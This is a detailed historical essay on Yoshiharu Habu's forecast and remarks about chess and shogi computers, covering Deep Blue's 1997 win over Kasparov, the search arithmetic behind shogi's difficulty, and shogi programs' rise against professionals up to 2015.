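# Yoshiharu Habu on chess computers, Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov

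## Chess, shogi and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997

Yoshiharu Habu (born 1970) is a Japanese professional player of shogi, the Japanese form of chess, and one of the strongest chess players in Japan. He turned professional in December 1985, at fifteen, and in February 1996 became the first player to hold all seven of shogi's major titles at once. He has won 99 major titles, and in November 2025 he became the first professional to reach 1,600 official wins. In chess, he earned the title of FIDE Master from the international chess federation in 2004. His Elo rating, a measure of playing strength calculated from results against rated opponents, peaked at 2415 in February 2014. According to Mihajlova (2014), he also has two International Master norms, which are qualifying results toward the next title up. That report, *Kasparov in Tokyo promoting chess, shogi and artificial intelligence*,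 covers two rapid games that Habu lost to the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov in November 2014.

Kasparov was the reigning champion when he lost a six-game match in May 1997 to Deep Blue, a supercomputer that IBM built to play chess. Shogi programs of that period were far from beating a champion. The best programs of 1995 played at about amateur 1-dan, the level of a good club player, according to *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004* by Takizawa, whose research group wrote the first shogi program in 1974. Takizawa also reports that Habu, when asked in 1996, expected a computer to beat him in 2015. Much of the gap between the two games comes from the shogi rule that lets players return captured pieces to the board as their own.

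### What makes shogi harder for a computer

Shogi is played on a board of 9 by 9 squares instead of 8 by 8 and starts with 40 pieces instead of 32, but these differences from chess are minor compared with the drop rule. A player who captures a piece keeps it in hand and may later use a turn to place it on an empty square as his own. There are few restrictions on drops. A player may not drop a pawn on a file where he already has an unpromoted one, or give mate by dropping a pawn, but he may give mate by dropping any other piece.

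Captured shogi pieces therefore never leave the game. Chess positions tend to get simpler as captures empty the board, but in shogi each capture gives the capturing side more options. Takizawa puts the average number of legal moves at about 35 in a chess position and about 80 in shogi, and says the shogi figure can easily pass 200 in the endgame, when both sides have several pieces in hand. Jeff Rollason, a British computer scientist who left a university job to work on his shogi program, called the drop rule "a nightmare" in The Seattle Times' *Computers Are Still No Match For Japan's Shogi Masters* (1999).

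Kunihito Hoki, who wrote the shogi program Bonanza, puts the number of possible games at about 10^120 for chess and 10^220 for shogi in his slides, *ゲーム木探索の最適制御* ("Optimal control of game-tree search"). *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) puts the number of possible positions at roughly 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi. These totals show only that a program must take shortcuts in both games, because no machine can enumerate either. The average number of possible moves per position is more useful, because it determines how fast the work grows as a program looks further ahead.

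Shogi positions are also harder to score. In chess, material (the total value of each side's pieces) dominates, and a player can almost never get enough compensation for a lost queen. In shogi, the safety of the king competes with material, and the balance between them shifts during the game. Losing a rook is often a disaster in the opening but can be irrelevant in the endgame, which is usually a race to give mate first. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* adds that four of the eight types of shogi piece move only one square at a time, compared with two of six in chess, so the exact position of the pieces matters more and a simple count of their values is a poorer guide.

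### How a classical engine chooses a move

*IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), by Deep Blue's chip designer, describes the method and traces it to a design that Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) calls it the search-evaluation architecture, after its two parts.

The program starts from the position on the board and generates every legal move, then every reply to each of those moves, and so on to a chosen depth, building a tree of continuations. Programmers count depth in plies, one ply being one move by one side. An evaluation function scores the position at the end of each branch by how good it is for the computer's side, usually in pawns or hundredths of a pawn. The program then carries the scores back up the tree using the minimax rule. Each position takes the highest score among the positions that can follow if the computer is to move,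 or the lowest if the opponent is to move, since the opponent will pick that one. The program then plays the move with the highest score.

A program can't search to the end of every game, so it has to stop somewhere and estimate the value of the position with an evaluation function. If it could search to the end, the function would need only three values (win, draw, loss) and the program would play perfectly. Stopping at a fixed depth can make the estimate misleading. If the last ply is a queen taking a pawn, the program counts a pawn won, even if the next move would have taken the queen. Programs therefore continue along captures, and sometimes checks, until the position settles down, a method called quiescence search. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one that looked four plies deeper without it.

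Alpha-beta search then lets the program skip most of the search without changing the result. Suppose the program has found that move A leads to a position worth at least +1 whatever the opponent does. It then looks at move B, and the first reply it examines leads to a position worth −2. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most −2, and the program can reject B without examining the other replies.

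How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. A program that always tries the best move first can search about twice as deep as plain minimax in the same time, while one that always tries the worst move first saves nothing.

### What Deep Blue's speed would buy in each game

With *b* legal moves per position, plain minimax to a depth of *d* plies has to examine about b^d positions. Best-case alpha-beta needs only about the square root of that, b^(d/2). Hoki writes the same thing for shogi as a fall from 80^n to 8.9^n, the square root of 80 being about 8.9. Turning the formula round gives the depth a program can reach if it has time for *N* positions:

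d ≈ 2 · log(N) / log(b)

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and a regulation chess game allowed about three minutes a move, so N = 200,000,000 × 180 = 3.6 × 10^10. The formula gives 13.7 plies with 35 moves per position, 11.1 with 80, and 9.2 in a shogi endgame with 200.

These are ideal figures. Hsu reports close to 40 billion positions a move, which agrees with the calculation, but an ordinary search depth of about 12 plies, a little under the ideal. That is about what one would expect, since real move ordering is imperfect and quiescence search takes at least half of the computing time. (Deep Blue also followed forcing lines, in which one side has few sensible replies, to a depth of about 40.)

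Even a loss of two or three plies matters in shogi. Kazuro Morita, the author of a well-known shogi program, told The Seattle Times that a good program would have to read at least 20 moves ahead, and that professionals could manage 30 to 40. If he was counting single moves by one side, as shogi players do, best-case alpha-beta would need to examine 80^10, or about 10^19, positions to search 20 moves ahead. That is some 300 million times what Deep Blue could examine in three minutes, which helps explain why *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes alpha-beta as working "just barely" for shogi.

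The calculation exaggerates the difficulty because alpha-beta is not the only way to prune. Strong programs also cut branches that look very unlikely to matter, accepting a small risk of error. Hoki estimated that with such methods each extra ply multiplied Bonanza's thinking time by about three in the opening and five in the endgame, compared with nine for alpha-beta alone. Researchers at the time did not regard shogi as hopeless. Matsubara, Iida and Grimbergen (1996), in *Natural Developments in Game Research*, proposed it as a good target for advanced work because they expected chess to stop being competitively interesting soon, and Hsu named it as a prime candidate for applying the skills that had gone into Deep Blue.

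### The 1996 match and the repairs after it

Kasparov had won both games of a 1989 match against Deep Thought, an earlier machine by Hsu and his colleagues. In February 1996 he played a six-game match against Deep Blue in Philadelphia and lost the first game. It was the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. He then won three of the remaining five games and drew two, winning the match 4–2. According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the consensus afterwards was that he had got stronger as the match went on, and that a longer match would only have increased his lead.

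Hsu drew a similar lesson from his machine's loss, that speed alone was not enough. The score was level after four games, but Kasparov then found gaps in the machine's chess knowledge and won the last two easily. For the rematch, IBM roughly doubled the speed, and the 1997 machine had 480 special-purpose chess chips. The team put at least as much effort into improving the evaluation function. It hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who played against the machine daily and took back moves until he found where it went wrong.

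Hsu gives an example in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005). Players learn from chess books to put their rooks on an open file, a column with no pawns. Benjamin pointed out that it is sometimes better to line the pieces up behind a file that is still closed and keep the option of opening it. The team added a bonus for that. By the end, the evaluation function had about 3,000 terms, and the engineers changed their weights between games during the match.

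### The 1997 match

The rematch ran from 3 to 11 May 1997 in Manhattan. Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four of the six points. He won the first game comfortably, and the machine played just as he had expected.

In game 2, Kasparov chose a closed position, of the kind computers were supposed to handle badly, and Deep Blue slowly restricted his play until he resigned. People still argue about its 37th move. Deep Blue could have won material with a queen move, but it played bishop to e4, a quiet move that left Kasparov no counterplay. He thought only the best human players could find such a move. Over lunch the next day, his team told him that the final position had been a draw, because he could have given perpetual check. After game 3, he suggested in public that humans might have been making moves for the machine. He asked how it could play so deeply at move 37 and then miss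 an "easy" draw.

Schaeffer and Plaat, both computer-games researchers, thought the answer obvious. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three. Its first choice was the queen move, but the score for that move fell as a deeper search revealed Black's compensation, and the program kept looking for something better. All of this was within its search depth, but the perpetual check was slightly beyond it. On this account, the limit on search depth explains both the good move and the bad one. Hsu's story about closed files also helps explain game 2, where Deep Blue did exactly what Benjamin had taught it, piling up its pieces behind a file and keeping the option of opening it while Kasparov defended. This evidence removes the reason for thinking that somebody must have interfered, although it doesn't strictly rule out interference.

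The next three games were drawn. Kasparov had the better chances in each and missed at least one win in game 4. In game 6, with the score level, he played the Caro-Kann, an opening he rarely used, and pushed a pawn to h6 on his seventh move. Deep Blue sacrificed a knight on e6. Kasparov's position was already lost, and he resigned after 19 moves and less than an hour. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

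Schaeffer and Plaat guessed that Kasparov had played two familiar moves in the wrong order. Hsu told the Computer History Museum that Kasparov was gambling, and there is good reason to believe Hsu. Commercial programs of the time lost the same position as White because they won back a pawn and gave up the attack. With its new weights for king safety, Deep Blue valued the attack at about three pawns, so it kept attacking.

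### Kasparov's account of the match

At the closing press conference, Kasparov said he was ashamed of his play and again suggested that IBM had cheated in game 2. Within weeks he wrote in *Time* magazine that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger" in that game, and that the achievement might deserve a Nobel Prize. He also complained in the article that he had not yet received the full printouts of its calculations, and demanded a ten-game rematch with an independent organiser. IBM declined and retired the machine. In a later essay in *The New York Review of Books*, Kasparov (2010) no longer described Deep Blue as having human qualities. He wrote that it was intelligent only in the way an alarm clock is, though losing to a "$10 million alarm clock" had not made him feel any better.

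Kasparov gave Doggers a longer account in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, twenty-seven years after the match. By then he had made his peace with IBM, but he was still not fully satisfied about game 2 because, he said, IBM never showed him the numbers that led Deep Blue to pass up pawns it could have won. He said he had resigned that game in a drawn position because he assumed a computer could not have overlooked anything, whereas against a human he would have tried the queen move that led to the draw. On game 6 he said, "I just believed it would never take on e6", which fits Hsu's view that he was gambling better than it fits a slip in the move order. He still found it suspicious that the IBM team had studied the position beforehand. Doggers answered that Hsu and Benjamin both said the knight sacrifice had been in the machine's opening book for weeks. Kasparov was relying on grandmaster Miguel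 Illescas's story that it was added at the last minute, but Doggers pointed out that Illescas had since deferred to Benjamin.

Kasparov's complaints about the conditions are stronger. IBM was both his opponent and the match organiser. The contract gave him access only to games that Deep Blue had played in official competitions, and there were none. The machine crashed during play, and he could not check what happened when the engineers restarted it. Schaeffer and Plaat accepted that paying all the officials put IBM in an awkward position, but remarked that this had not bothered Kasparov when he won in 1996. However, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, organised the 1996 match in Philadelphia, which partly answers their point. Kasparov also blamed himself for signing the contract and for agreeing to a schedule with no rest day between games 5 and 6, by which time,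 he said, "psychologically I was already crushed".

It is doubtful that Deep Blue was the better player in 1997. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov played better chess but failed to convert his chances. Hsu calculated a performance rating of about 2875 for the machine, against Kasparov's 2815, but warned that six games were too few to take it seriously. Kasparov believes he would have won a third match, but he also wrote in 2010 that computer superiority had always been "just a matter of time". In 2003 he could only draw matches with two programs running on commercially available servers, and he told Doggers that the contest between humans and chess machines was over by 2005 or 2006.

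## Habu's 1996 forecast and his first remarks on Deep Blue

Habu made his forecast at the height of his career. The Japan Times' *Japan's king of the board* (2007) dates his seventh simultaneous title to 14 February 1996, when he was 25. Kasparov beat Deep Blue in Philadelphia the same month. Shogi programs still could not seriously challenge a professional. Asked when a computer would win, Habu said 2015.

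### What Habu forecast

The evidence for this answer is thin. Takizawa, who co-founded Japan's Computer Shogi Association in 1986, writes that somebody asked Habu in 1996 when a computer would beat him, and that "2015" was his "clear answer". *Computer Shogi through 2000*, a conference paper by Takizawa and Grimbergen (2000), had already reported it in the same words. Because Takizawa wrote or co-wrote both accounts, they count as a single source, though he was well placed to know.

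Both accounts present the answer as a forecast of Habu's own defeat, which may not be what he meant. He was reportedly answering a 1996 survey in the Japan Shogi Association's yearbook that asked professionals when a computer would beat a professional. If so, Takizawa changed a forecast about professionals in general into one about Habu himself.

The difference matters because beating Habu was much harder than beating just any professional. Japan had 156 male professionals in 2007, according to The Japan Times, and a win against even the weakest of them on a bad day would have counted as beating a professional. Beating Habu in 1996 would have meant beating the holder of every major title. Programs beat an active professional in 2013, in a series of public matches called the Denō-sen, but did not beat a reigning holder of the Meijin title until 2017. The forecast therefore looks slightly late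 if the question was about beating any professional, and somewhat early if it was about beating a top champion.

In either form, the forecast was not a reaction to Kasparov's defeat, which came in May 1997. When Habu made it in 1996, Deep Blue had at most taken one game from Kasparov, the world champion, in a match it lost 4–2. Neither Takizawa nor the newspaper that interviewed Habu in 1999 gives his reasons for choosing 2015. Takizawa does call him one of the few professionals who recognised how much shogi programs had improved. Habu may plausibly have had that progress in mind, but this inference rests on Takizawa's opinion of him.

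### What others expected in the late 1990s

Earlier forecasts about computer shogi had been too cautious. When Takizawa's group wrote the first shogi program in 1974, the game seemed so complex that people expected programs to need about 50 years to reach amateur 1-dan, but they reached it in about 21. The field was also growing quickly. The computer shogi championship had six entrants when it began in 1990, 25 in January 1996, and 40 in March 1999.

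Deep Blue's win made the question popular in Japan. In *Man vs. Machine*, a newspaper column of June 1997, Scott Hards mentioned talk that it was only a matter of time before programs beat the best shogi and Go players, and he thought this was probably true. In his view, the match had shown that chess was "a giant math problem" and that a machine could win without any intelligence. If that is right, shogi is just a larger problem of the same kind, and the only open question is when programs will beat its best players.

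Specialists were less sure that calculation would be enough. The Japanese title of *Computer Shogi Will Come of Age*, a 1998 article in the journal of the Information Processing Society of Japan, is a question about whether a computer can beat the Meijin, from a professional player's point of view. At an international tournament in Tokyo the next year, participants spent an entire session discussing whether a computer could learn shogi intuition and how soon computers might catch up.

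The Seattle Times, which covered that tournament in October 1999, reported that predictions of when a computer might beat Habu ranged from ten years to never, but did not name the people who made them. The earliest prediction pointed to 2009, six years before Habu's own date.

The programmers the newspaper quoted expected a long wait because of the drop rule and the depth of search that shogi demands. Rollason said a chess player typically has 20 to 30 moves to consider, while a shogi player can have as many as 536. This overstates the gap because it compares a typical number for chess with a maximum for shogi. Takizawa's averages of 35 for chess and 80 for shogi are a fairer comparison. Morita's requirement that a good program read at least 20 moves ahead is more daunting, as the calculation below shows.

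But both reasons concern the amount of calculation, and computers were getting faster every year, so they support a late date rather than "never". Someone who says "never" has to argue that strong shogi needs a kind of judgement that no programmer could put into a machine. Rollason's experience is weak evidence against that argument. He admitted that he was a bad player who lost every game to his program, yet it finished third in the computer championships of both 1998 and 1999.

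### Habu's remarks in 1999

In the same article, Habu joked about playing a two-day game against a computer like Deep Blue: "I want the computer's power to be shut off while I'm resting." In several shogi title matches, each game lasts two days, with a break overnight. Kasparov also regretted not having a rest day before his last game against Deep Blue in 1997.

The joke has a serious point, and a rough calculation (not Habu's) shows how large the advantage could be. A machine that thought for 12 hours overnight instead of three minutes would have 240 times as long. By the formula for ideal alpha-beta search, with 80 legal moves per position, this is worth

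2 · log(240) / log(80) ≈ 2.5 plies.

That is almost all of the search depth Deep Blue would lose by moving from chess to shogi at the same speed. It is an upper limit, because the player to move at the break seals his next move in an envelope. If the human sealed the move, the machine would have to divide its overnight search among the moves he might have chosen.

Habu also said that he would rather a machine opponent played "computer-like shogi" than "human-like shogi". The newspaper says in the same sentence that human-like play might be unnerving, but it is unclear whether this was Habu's reason or the reporter's explanation.

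He did not define either term, but the history of chess programming suggests one meaning. According to Hitoshi Matsubara, a Japanese artificial intelligence researcher, early chess programs imitated people by using chess knowledge to select a few promising moves, as a human player does by intuition. But the knowledge was too poor, and the selection often left out the right move. Chess programmers turned to searching every legal move in the 1970s. Matsubara compares machine and human intelligence to aeroplanes and birds, which both fly but on different principles. In this sense, computer-like shogi would be the play of a program that searches widely but has little judgement, and a professional could expect to recognise its weaknesses.

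In the article's next sentence, the reporter wrote that some people argued Kasparov was the better player and lost because the computer's "distinctly nonhuman style" rattled him. The reporter did not attribute this view to Habu, though it is easy to read it as his. It also fits poorly with what Habu said, because if a nonhuman style caused Kasparov's loss, Habu was asking for the more dangerous opponent.

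The match supports Habu's preference more than the reporter's explanation. Kasparov won the game in which Deep Blue played as he expected a computer to, and the bishop move in game 2 unsettled him because it seemed human. The article does not show whether Habu had this in mind.

Habu's only other remark in it was about the North Korean programmers whose shogi program had come third in the tournament. They had never visited Japan, and he suggested that the authorities were afraid they would defect.

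### Would faster computers alone have been enough by 2015?

One way to test Habu's date is to estimate when a computer could search shogi as deeply as Deep Blue had searched chess. The estimate that follows is an illustration, and there is no sign that Habu reasoned this way.

For ideal alpha-beta search to a depth of *d* plies, the number of positions needed in shogi, divided by the number needed in chess, is

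(80/35)^(d/2).

For Deep Blue's ideal depth of 13.7 plies, this comes to about 290. A computer 290 times as fast as Deep Blue is a little over eight doublings away. If speed doubles every 18 months, that takes about 12 years, which gives 2009. If it doubles every two years, the date is 2013.

These dates are close to Habu's, but small changes in the assumptions move them a long way:

| Search required in shogi | Speed needed, relative to Deep Blue | Doublings | Date, at 18 months each |
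|---|---|---|---|
| 12 plies, 80 moves per position | 140 times | 7 | 2008 |
| 13.7 plies, 80 moves per position | 290 times | 8 | 2009 |
| 13.7 plies, 200 moves per position (endgame) | 150,000 times | 17 | 2023 |
| 20 plies, 80 moves per position (Morita's minimum) | 300 million times | 28 | 2039 |

(The first row uses the depth that Deep Blue ordinarily reached, and compares it with an ideal chess search of the same depth.)

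The method can give any date from 2008 to 2039, so it does not confirm 2015, but that range shows why informed people in 1999 could disagree so widely. Someone who thought Deep Blue's depth would be enough had reason to expect a result within about ten years, while someone who took Morita's figure literally could reasonably think he would not live to see it.

The two late dates are probably too pessimistic. In the endgame, programs can use a separate solver that looks for forced mates and considers only checks by the attacking side. That leaves an average of about five moves per position instead of 200, and by 2002 the best solver could solve almost all of the known mating problems longer than 300 plies. The solver helps only when every attacking move is a check, but shogi games often end that way.

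A program also doesn't need to search every line to 20 plies. Gekisashi, which won the 2002 computer championship, used professional game records to estimate how likely a player was to choose each type of move. Moving a rook out of attack, for example, had a probability of 0.7. The program multiplied these probabilities along a line and stopped when the product fell below a threshold. With an illustrative threshold of 0.01, a line of moves with probability 0.7 would run for 12 plies, while one with probability 0.1 would stop after two. Pruning can greatly reduce the work. If each extra ply multiplies the work by five, the upper end of Hoki's estimate for Bonanza, searching shogi to 13.7 plies takes about a tenth as many positions as Deep Blue examined in three minutes.

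The calculation's most important omission has the opposite effect. It assumes that equal depth gives equal strength, but a search also depends on how accurately the program scores the positions it reaches, and shogi positions are harder to score. Hoki writes that full-width search with a simple evaluation function is enough to beat people at chess, though "simple" understates the work IBM put into Deep Blue's function. In shogi, the programmer also has to change the weights as the game goes on. According to Takizawa, strong programs give the king's safety almost no weight in the opening, where they mainly count material, the defensive formation around the king, the mobility of the rook and bishop, and control of the central squares. They raise the weight of king safety through the middle game and put it above material in the endgame. A program that makes the change too early or too late will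 misjudge positions however fast it runs. Deeper search makes up for some of these errors, but the doubling calculation doesn't measure how many.

Drops also make a search to a given depth less reliable. A player who faces mate can often drop one piece after another to give check. Each check and its reply use up two plies, so enough of them push the mate beyond the depth where the program stops searching. The program then wrongly concludes that the player has escaped. IS Shogi, a four-time champion program, dealt with this by storing mating sequences it had already found and trying them again after the checks ran out.

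Finally, the calculation starts from a shogi machine as fast as Deep Blue was in 1997, but nobody had built one. The programs at the 1999 tournament ran on ordinary personal computers. Hsu was interested in designing a shogi chip, but by 2004 he had taken no concrete steps towards it.

By that year, programs had improved a great deal but were still well short of Habu. The professional Kiyokazu Katsumata rated the best of them at about amateur 5-dan. In 2003 he lost an exhibition game to IS Shogi after starting without his rook and bishop, and in 2004 he lost to YSS after giving up only his rook. Takizawa writes that almost nobody had imagined a program could beat a professional at that handicap, and that student champions used to win such games only about a third of the time. Takizawa thought 2015 sounded reasonable, but warned that much work remained, since Habu would be only 45 and still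 at his peak, and that beating him might take special hardware like Deep Blue's.

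## Shogi programs overtake the professionals, 2005 to 2017

In September 2005 the professional Takanori Hashimoto, a 5-dan, nearly lost an even game to a program called TACOS. He was behind in the opening and middle game and recovered only at the end. In his lecture *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on artificial intelligence"), the professional Kazuki Kimura (2018) recalls that Kunio Yonenaga, the president of the Japan Shogi Association, then forbade professionals to play programs in public without permission. Yonenaga feared that a casual defeat would damage the profession's reputation, and he wanted any such game to be a large, sponsored event. From then on the association decided when programs could play professionals and which professionals they could face, so the dates of later defeats partly reflect its decisions.

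### How Bonanza learned to score positions

Bonanza had appeared as free software that June. Its author, Kunihito Hoki, was a chemist who came across papers on computer chess in the summer of 2004 and decided to write a shogi program that worked the same way. Like Deep Blue, it considered every legal move, whereas a program like Gekisashi concentrated on moves a professional was likely to play. Hoki's slides show the difference in a test position where professionals had considered three moves. Bonanza searched about 100 million positions and devoted 43 per cent of them to a rook move the professionals had not considered, but it finally chose one of their three.

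Hoki took his program's search method from chess, but he set its evaluation function using mathematics from his work on controlling chemical reactions. He had the computer find about 10,000 weights from 30,000 professional games and 30,000 games played online, whereas IBM's engineers had adjusted Deep Blue's thousands of weights largely by hand.

The idea was to choose weights that made the program agree with strong players. For each position in the game records, Bonanza scored the move that the player had made and every other legal move, using a very short search. Hoki then looked for the weights *v* that made this total as small as possible:

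J(v) = Σ T(score of another legal move − score of the move played)

The sum runs over all the other legal moves in all the positions. T is close to 0 when the player's move scores clearly higher and close to 1 when the other move does. If five of the 80 legal moves scored clearly higher than the professional's choice, the position would add about 5 to the sum. T rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the computer can calculate which way to change each weight to reduce J. It changes all the weights a little, searches the positions again and repeats. Hoki also fixed the total value of the pieces, to rule out the useless solution in which every weight is zero, and penalised large weights so that the program would not learn chance patterns in its sample.

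Shogi players would recognise some of what Bonanza learned. When a king was on one of its usual castle squares, Bonanza gave an enemy gold general beside it a bonus of up to 450 points, when a pawn was worth 106. It had learned from the games alone that a threat to the king can outweigh material. Its values were less reliable for positions with few examples in the game records. For a king deep in enemy territory, the bonus for an enemy rook dropped from 344 to −400 between neighbouring squares, which can't be right.

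*Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* (Hoki and Kaneko, 2014) explains why this approach suited shogi. Shogi programs can't look up solved endgames in a database, as chess programs can, so their strength depends more on the evaluation function. Hoki and Kaneko's later version of the method adjusted about 40 million weights. They knew of no published learning method for chess that had matched the best handmade evaluation functions, so shogi programmers were ahead of chess programmers on this point.

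### Watanabe's win and Habu's rating of Bonanza

Bonanza won the world computer championship in May 2006 at its first attempt. On 21 March 2007 it played Akira Watanabe, the 22-year-old holder of the Ryūō, one of the two most prestigious titles. Each side had two hours, then a minute a move, and Bonanza resigned after 112 moves. The Japan Times' *Computer no match for the king of shogi* (2007) reported the result, which most people had expected.

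Bonanza played better than the headline suggests. Kaneko and Tanaka (2013) report in *多数の計算機を活用したゲーム木探索技術の進歩* ("Advances in game-tree search using many computers") that the game was close until the endgame, where Bonanza overlooked a danger. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* recounts that Watanabe said afterwards he regretted agreeing to play, because he felt he could have lost. Kimura remembers how tense Watanabe looked, and says this was the first time he himself thought a professional might lose. Earlier programs had been strong at finding mates but made such bad moves in the opening and middle game that they rarely got the chance, so a program that reached the endgame on level terms was a greater threat.

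Habu reviewed the game in the evening edition of the *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* (Nikkei) on 26 March. He reportedly rated Bonanza's play at 2-dan in the *shōreikai*, the association's apprentice school, where players turn professional at 4-dan. Apprentice grades are much harder to earn than amateur ones, so an apprentice 2-dan would normally beat an amateur 5-dan. Hoki, Bonanza's author, put the programs of the time at a little above amateur 5-dan, so Habu's rating was, if anything, higher than Hoki's.

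The next results gave no reason to rate programs higher. In May 2007 Bonanza finished fourth in the computer championship, and the winner, YSS, then lost a 15-minute game to a leading amateur. In June 2008 the *Yomiuri Shimbun* quoted Watanabe as saying he thought he could beat shogi software for another ten years. That would have been until 2018, three years after Habu's date.

### Akara against Ichiyo Shimizu, 2010

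The Information Processing Society of Japan wanted a shogi program to play a top professional for the society's fiftieth anniversary in 2010. Matsubara, who led the programming side, says the idea came up over drinks after a board meeting. The plan was to play a women's professional in early 2009, a male professional that autumn, and a top player in 2010. The organisers hoped the top player would be Habu, who then held the Meijin title, one of the two most prestigious in shogi. But the likely sponsor withdrew, the financial crisis made it impossible to find another, and only the game with a women's professional took place.

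Ichiyo Shimizu, the leading women's player, played Akara 2010 at the University of Tokyo on 11 October 2010. Each side had three hours, then a minute per move. Akara combined four programs, all former computer shogi champions, that chose moves by vote. Gekisashi's vote counted for three points and those of GPS Shogi, Bonanza and YSS for two each, so any two of the others could together outvote Gekisashi. If the four disagreed after about two minutes, they searched further and voted again, for up to eight minutes in total. Akara's team chose its opening, a sharp line meant to avoid slow manoeuvring. Shimizu had chances in the middle game, but she used up her time, made a mistake and lost in 86 moves.

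The organisers had Kasparov's complaints about Deep Blue in mind, so they explained Akara's workings to Shimizu and gave her the four programs to practise against. Some people still thought it unfair to use more than 100 computers against one woman, though the extra machines may have mattered little. Kaneko and Tanaka, whose team supplied the cluster's software, write that the cluster's contribution to Akara's strength was unclear, so it had little weight in the vote. Others objected that four programs had ganged up on one player. Matsubara had not expected this, because programmers see four programs working together as one program.

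Matsubara called the game the first win by a computer over a professional. But women professionals have separate ranks, and no woman had then qualified for the ranks in which Habu and Watanabe played, so the win may not count as one over a professional in the sense of the 1996 survey. Afterwards Matsubara predicted that computers would be able to beat the top professionals by 2015 at the latest, the same year Habu had named fourteen years earlier.

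### The Denō-sen, 2012 to 2014

Yonenaga got his large event with the Denō-sen, which the internet company Dwango broadcast. He played the first game himself in January 2012, when he was 68 and retired. His opponent, Bonkras, was one of many programs built on Bonanza, whose source code Hoki had published. Takizawa's 2020 history of the computer championship says that ten of the 40 entrants in 2013 used that code. Hoki advised Yonenaga that these programs behaved oddly if he opened by moving his king to an unusual square. After many practice games, Yonenaga opened that way and held Bonkras back for a time, but he lost.

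From 2013 the association put up five active professionals against five programs. These are the main even games of the period, with the professionals' score first:

| Date | Professional side | Program side | Time each | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Akira Watanabe (Ryūō) | Bonanza | 2 hours | 1–0 |
| October 2010 | Ichiyo Shimizu (women's professional) | Akara 2010 | 3 hours | 0–1 |
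| January 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga (retired) | Bonkras | 3 hours | 0–1 |
| March–April 2013 | Five active professionals | Five programs | 4 hours | 1–3, one draw |
| March–April 2014 | Five active professionals | Five programs | 5 hours | 1–4 |
| March–April 2015 | Five active professionals | Five programs | 5 hours | 3–2 |
| April–May 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki (Eiō) | Ponanza | 8 hours | 0–2 |
| April–May 2017 | Amahiko Sato (Meijin and Eiō) | Ponanza | 5 hours | 0–2 |

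On 30 March 2013 the program Ponanza beat Shin'ichi Sato, a 4-dan, who became the first active professional to lose to a program. Three weeks later GPS Shogi beat Hiroyuki Miura, which was a greater shock because Miura was an 8-dan in the top class of the professional league. GPS Shogi ran on 679 computers, most of them iMacs from university teaching rooms. Its developers, Kaneko and Tanaka, wanted hardware to match Deep Blue's, partly so that nobody could say Japanese scientists had thought shogi needed less powerful hardware than chess. GPS Shogi examined about 250 million positions a second, a quarter more than Deep Blue.

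A master program assigned the positions after the most promising moves to separate machines and left all the remaining moves to a single machine. After each move in the game, it reassigned machines from lines that could no longer occur to new ones. This let the 675 machines that did the main search look about four plies deeper, which means that the master program was following only about five moves per position (5.1 to the fourth power is roughly 675). Dividing the work equally among all 80 legal moves would have gained only about one and a half plies. Professionals who went through the game found no single bad move by Miura, but GPS Shogi had played slightly better throughout.

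To match Deep Blue's search depth with alpha-beta search alone, GPS Shogi would have needed 290 times Deep Blue's speed, and it was nowhere near that fast. The programmers made up the difference with selective search and better evaluation. In 2014 the organisers limited each program to a single six-core processor, so the programs ran on ordinary computers rather than special hardware like Deep Blue's. Ponanza examined about 3 million positions a second, less than a fiftieth of Deep Blue's speed, and the programs still beat the professionals 4–1.

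Habu told the *Asahi Shimbun* after the 2014 match that the machines had seemed "extraordinarily strong" to him. Seven years earlier, he had rated the best of them as an apprentice. His opinion of the programs had risen, but he did not mention chess in either remark, so they do not show whether he thought shogi was following the same course as chess.

### Kasparov and Habu in Tokyo, November 2014

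Dwango brought Kasparov to Tokyo to promote the next Denō-sen, and on 28 November 2014 he and Habu played two games of chess. According to Friedel (2014), in *Kasparov vs Habu, Chess vs Shogi legend*, each player had 25 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. Kasparov won both games. He had retired from competitive chess and joked that Habu now played more of it than he did, but admitted that he had "everything to lose".

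Kasparov also performed the *furigoma*, the tossing of pieces that decides who moves first, for the coming match against the programs. According to Mihajlova, he said he was "fully on the side of the humans" and hoped his toss would bring them luck. Crowther (2014), in *Kasparov beats Habu in Tokyo Chess Exhibition 2014*, reports that Kasparov also talked about computers and shogi, but does not quote him. None of the three reports quotes Habu, so they don't show what he thought about Kasparov's experience with Deep Blue or about his own prospects.

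They could also give a false impression of his part in the event. Crowther writes that the chess games came before Habu's own exhibitions against shogi computers, but Habu did not play in the Denō-sen. Friedel and Mihajlova both describe the human team as the five top players in shogi, but the 2015 team included neither Habu nor Watanabe.

### The 2015 match and the society's declaration

The professionals won that match 3–2, their only team victory. They had been able to practise against the programs beforehand, and two of the wins exposed specific faults. Selene lost by making an illegal move after Takuya Nagase gave check with a bishop that he had chosen not to promote. Promoting a bishop is nearly always better, so programmers often saved time by leaving out the alternative, and Hoki's slides list it among the moves Bonanza ignored. AWAKE's programmer resigned after 21 moves when Chikara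 Akutsu led the program into a trap that amateurs had already discovered. These two wins are weak evidence of who would have won a long series against corrected programs.

A few months later the Information Processing Society ended its project, saying it had in effect achieved its aim. Matsubara wrote in the declaration, *コンピュータ将棋プロジェクトの終了宣言* (2015), that computer shogi had caught up with the top professionals by February of that year. He meant that a program would probably win more games than it lost over many games, not that it would win every time. A program that won 60 per cent of its games against a champion would easily pass this test but would still lose a five-game match about a third of the time.

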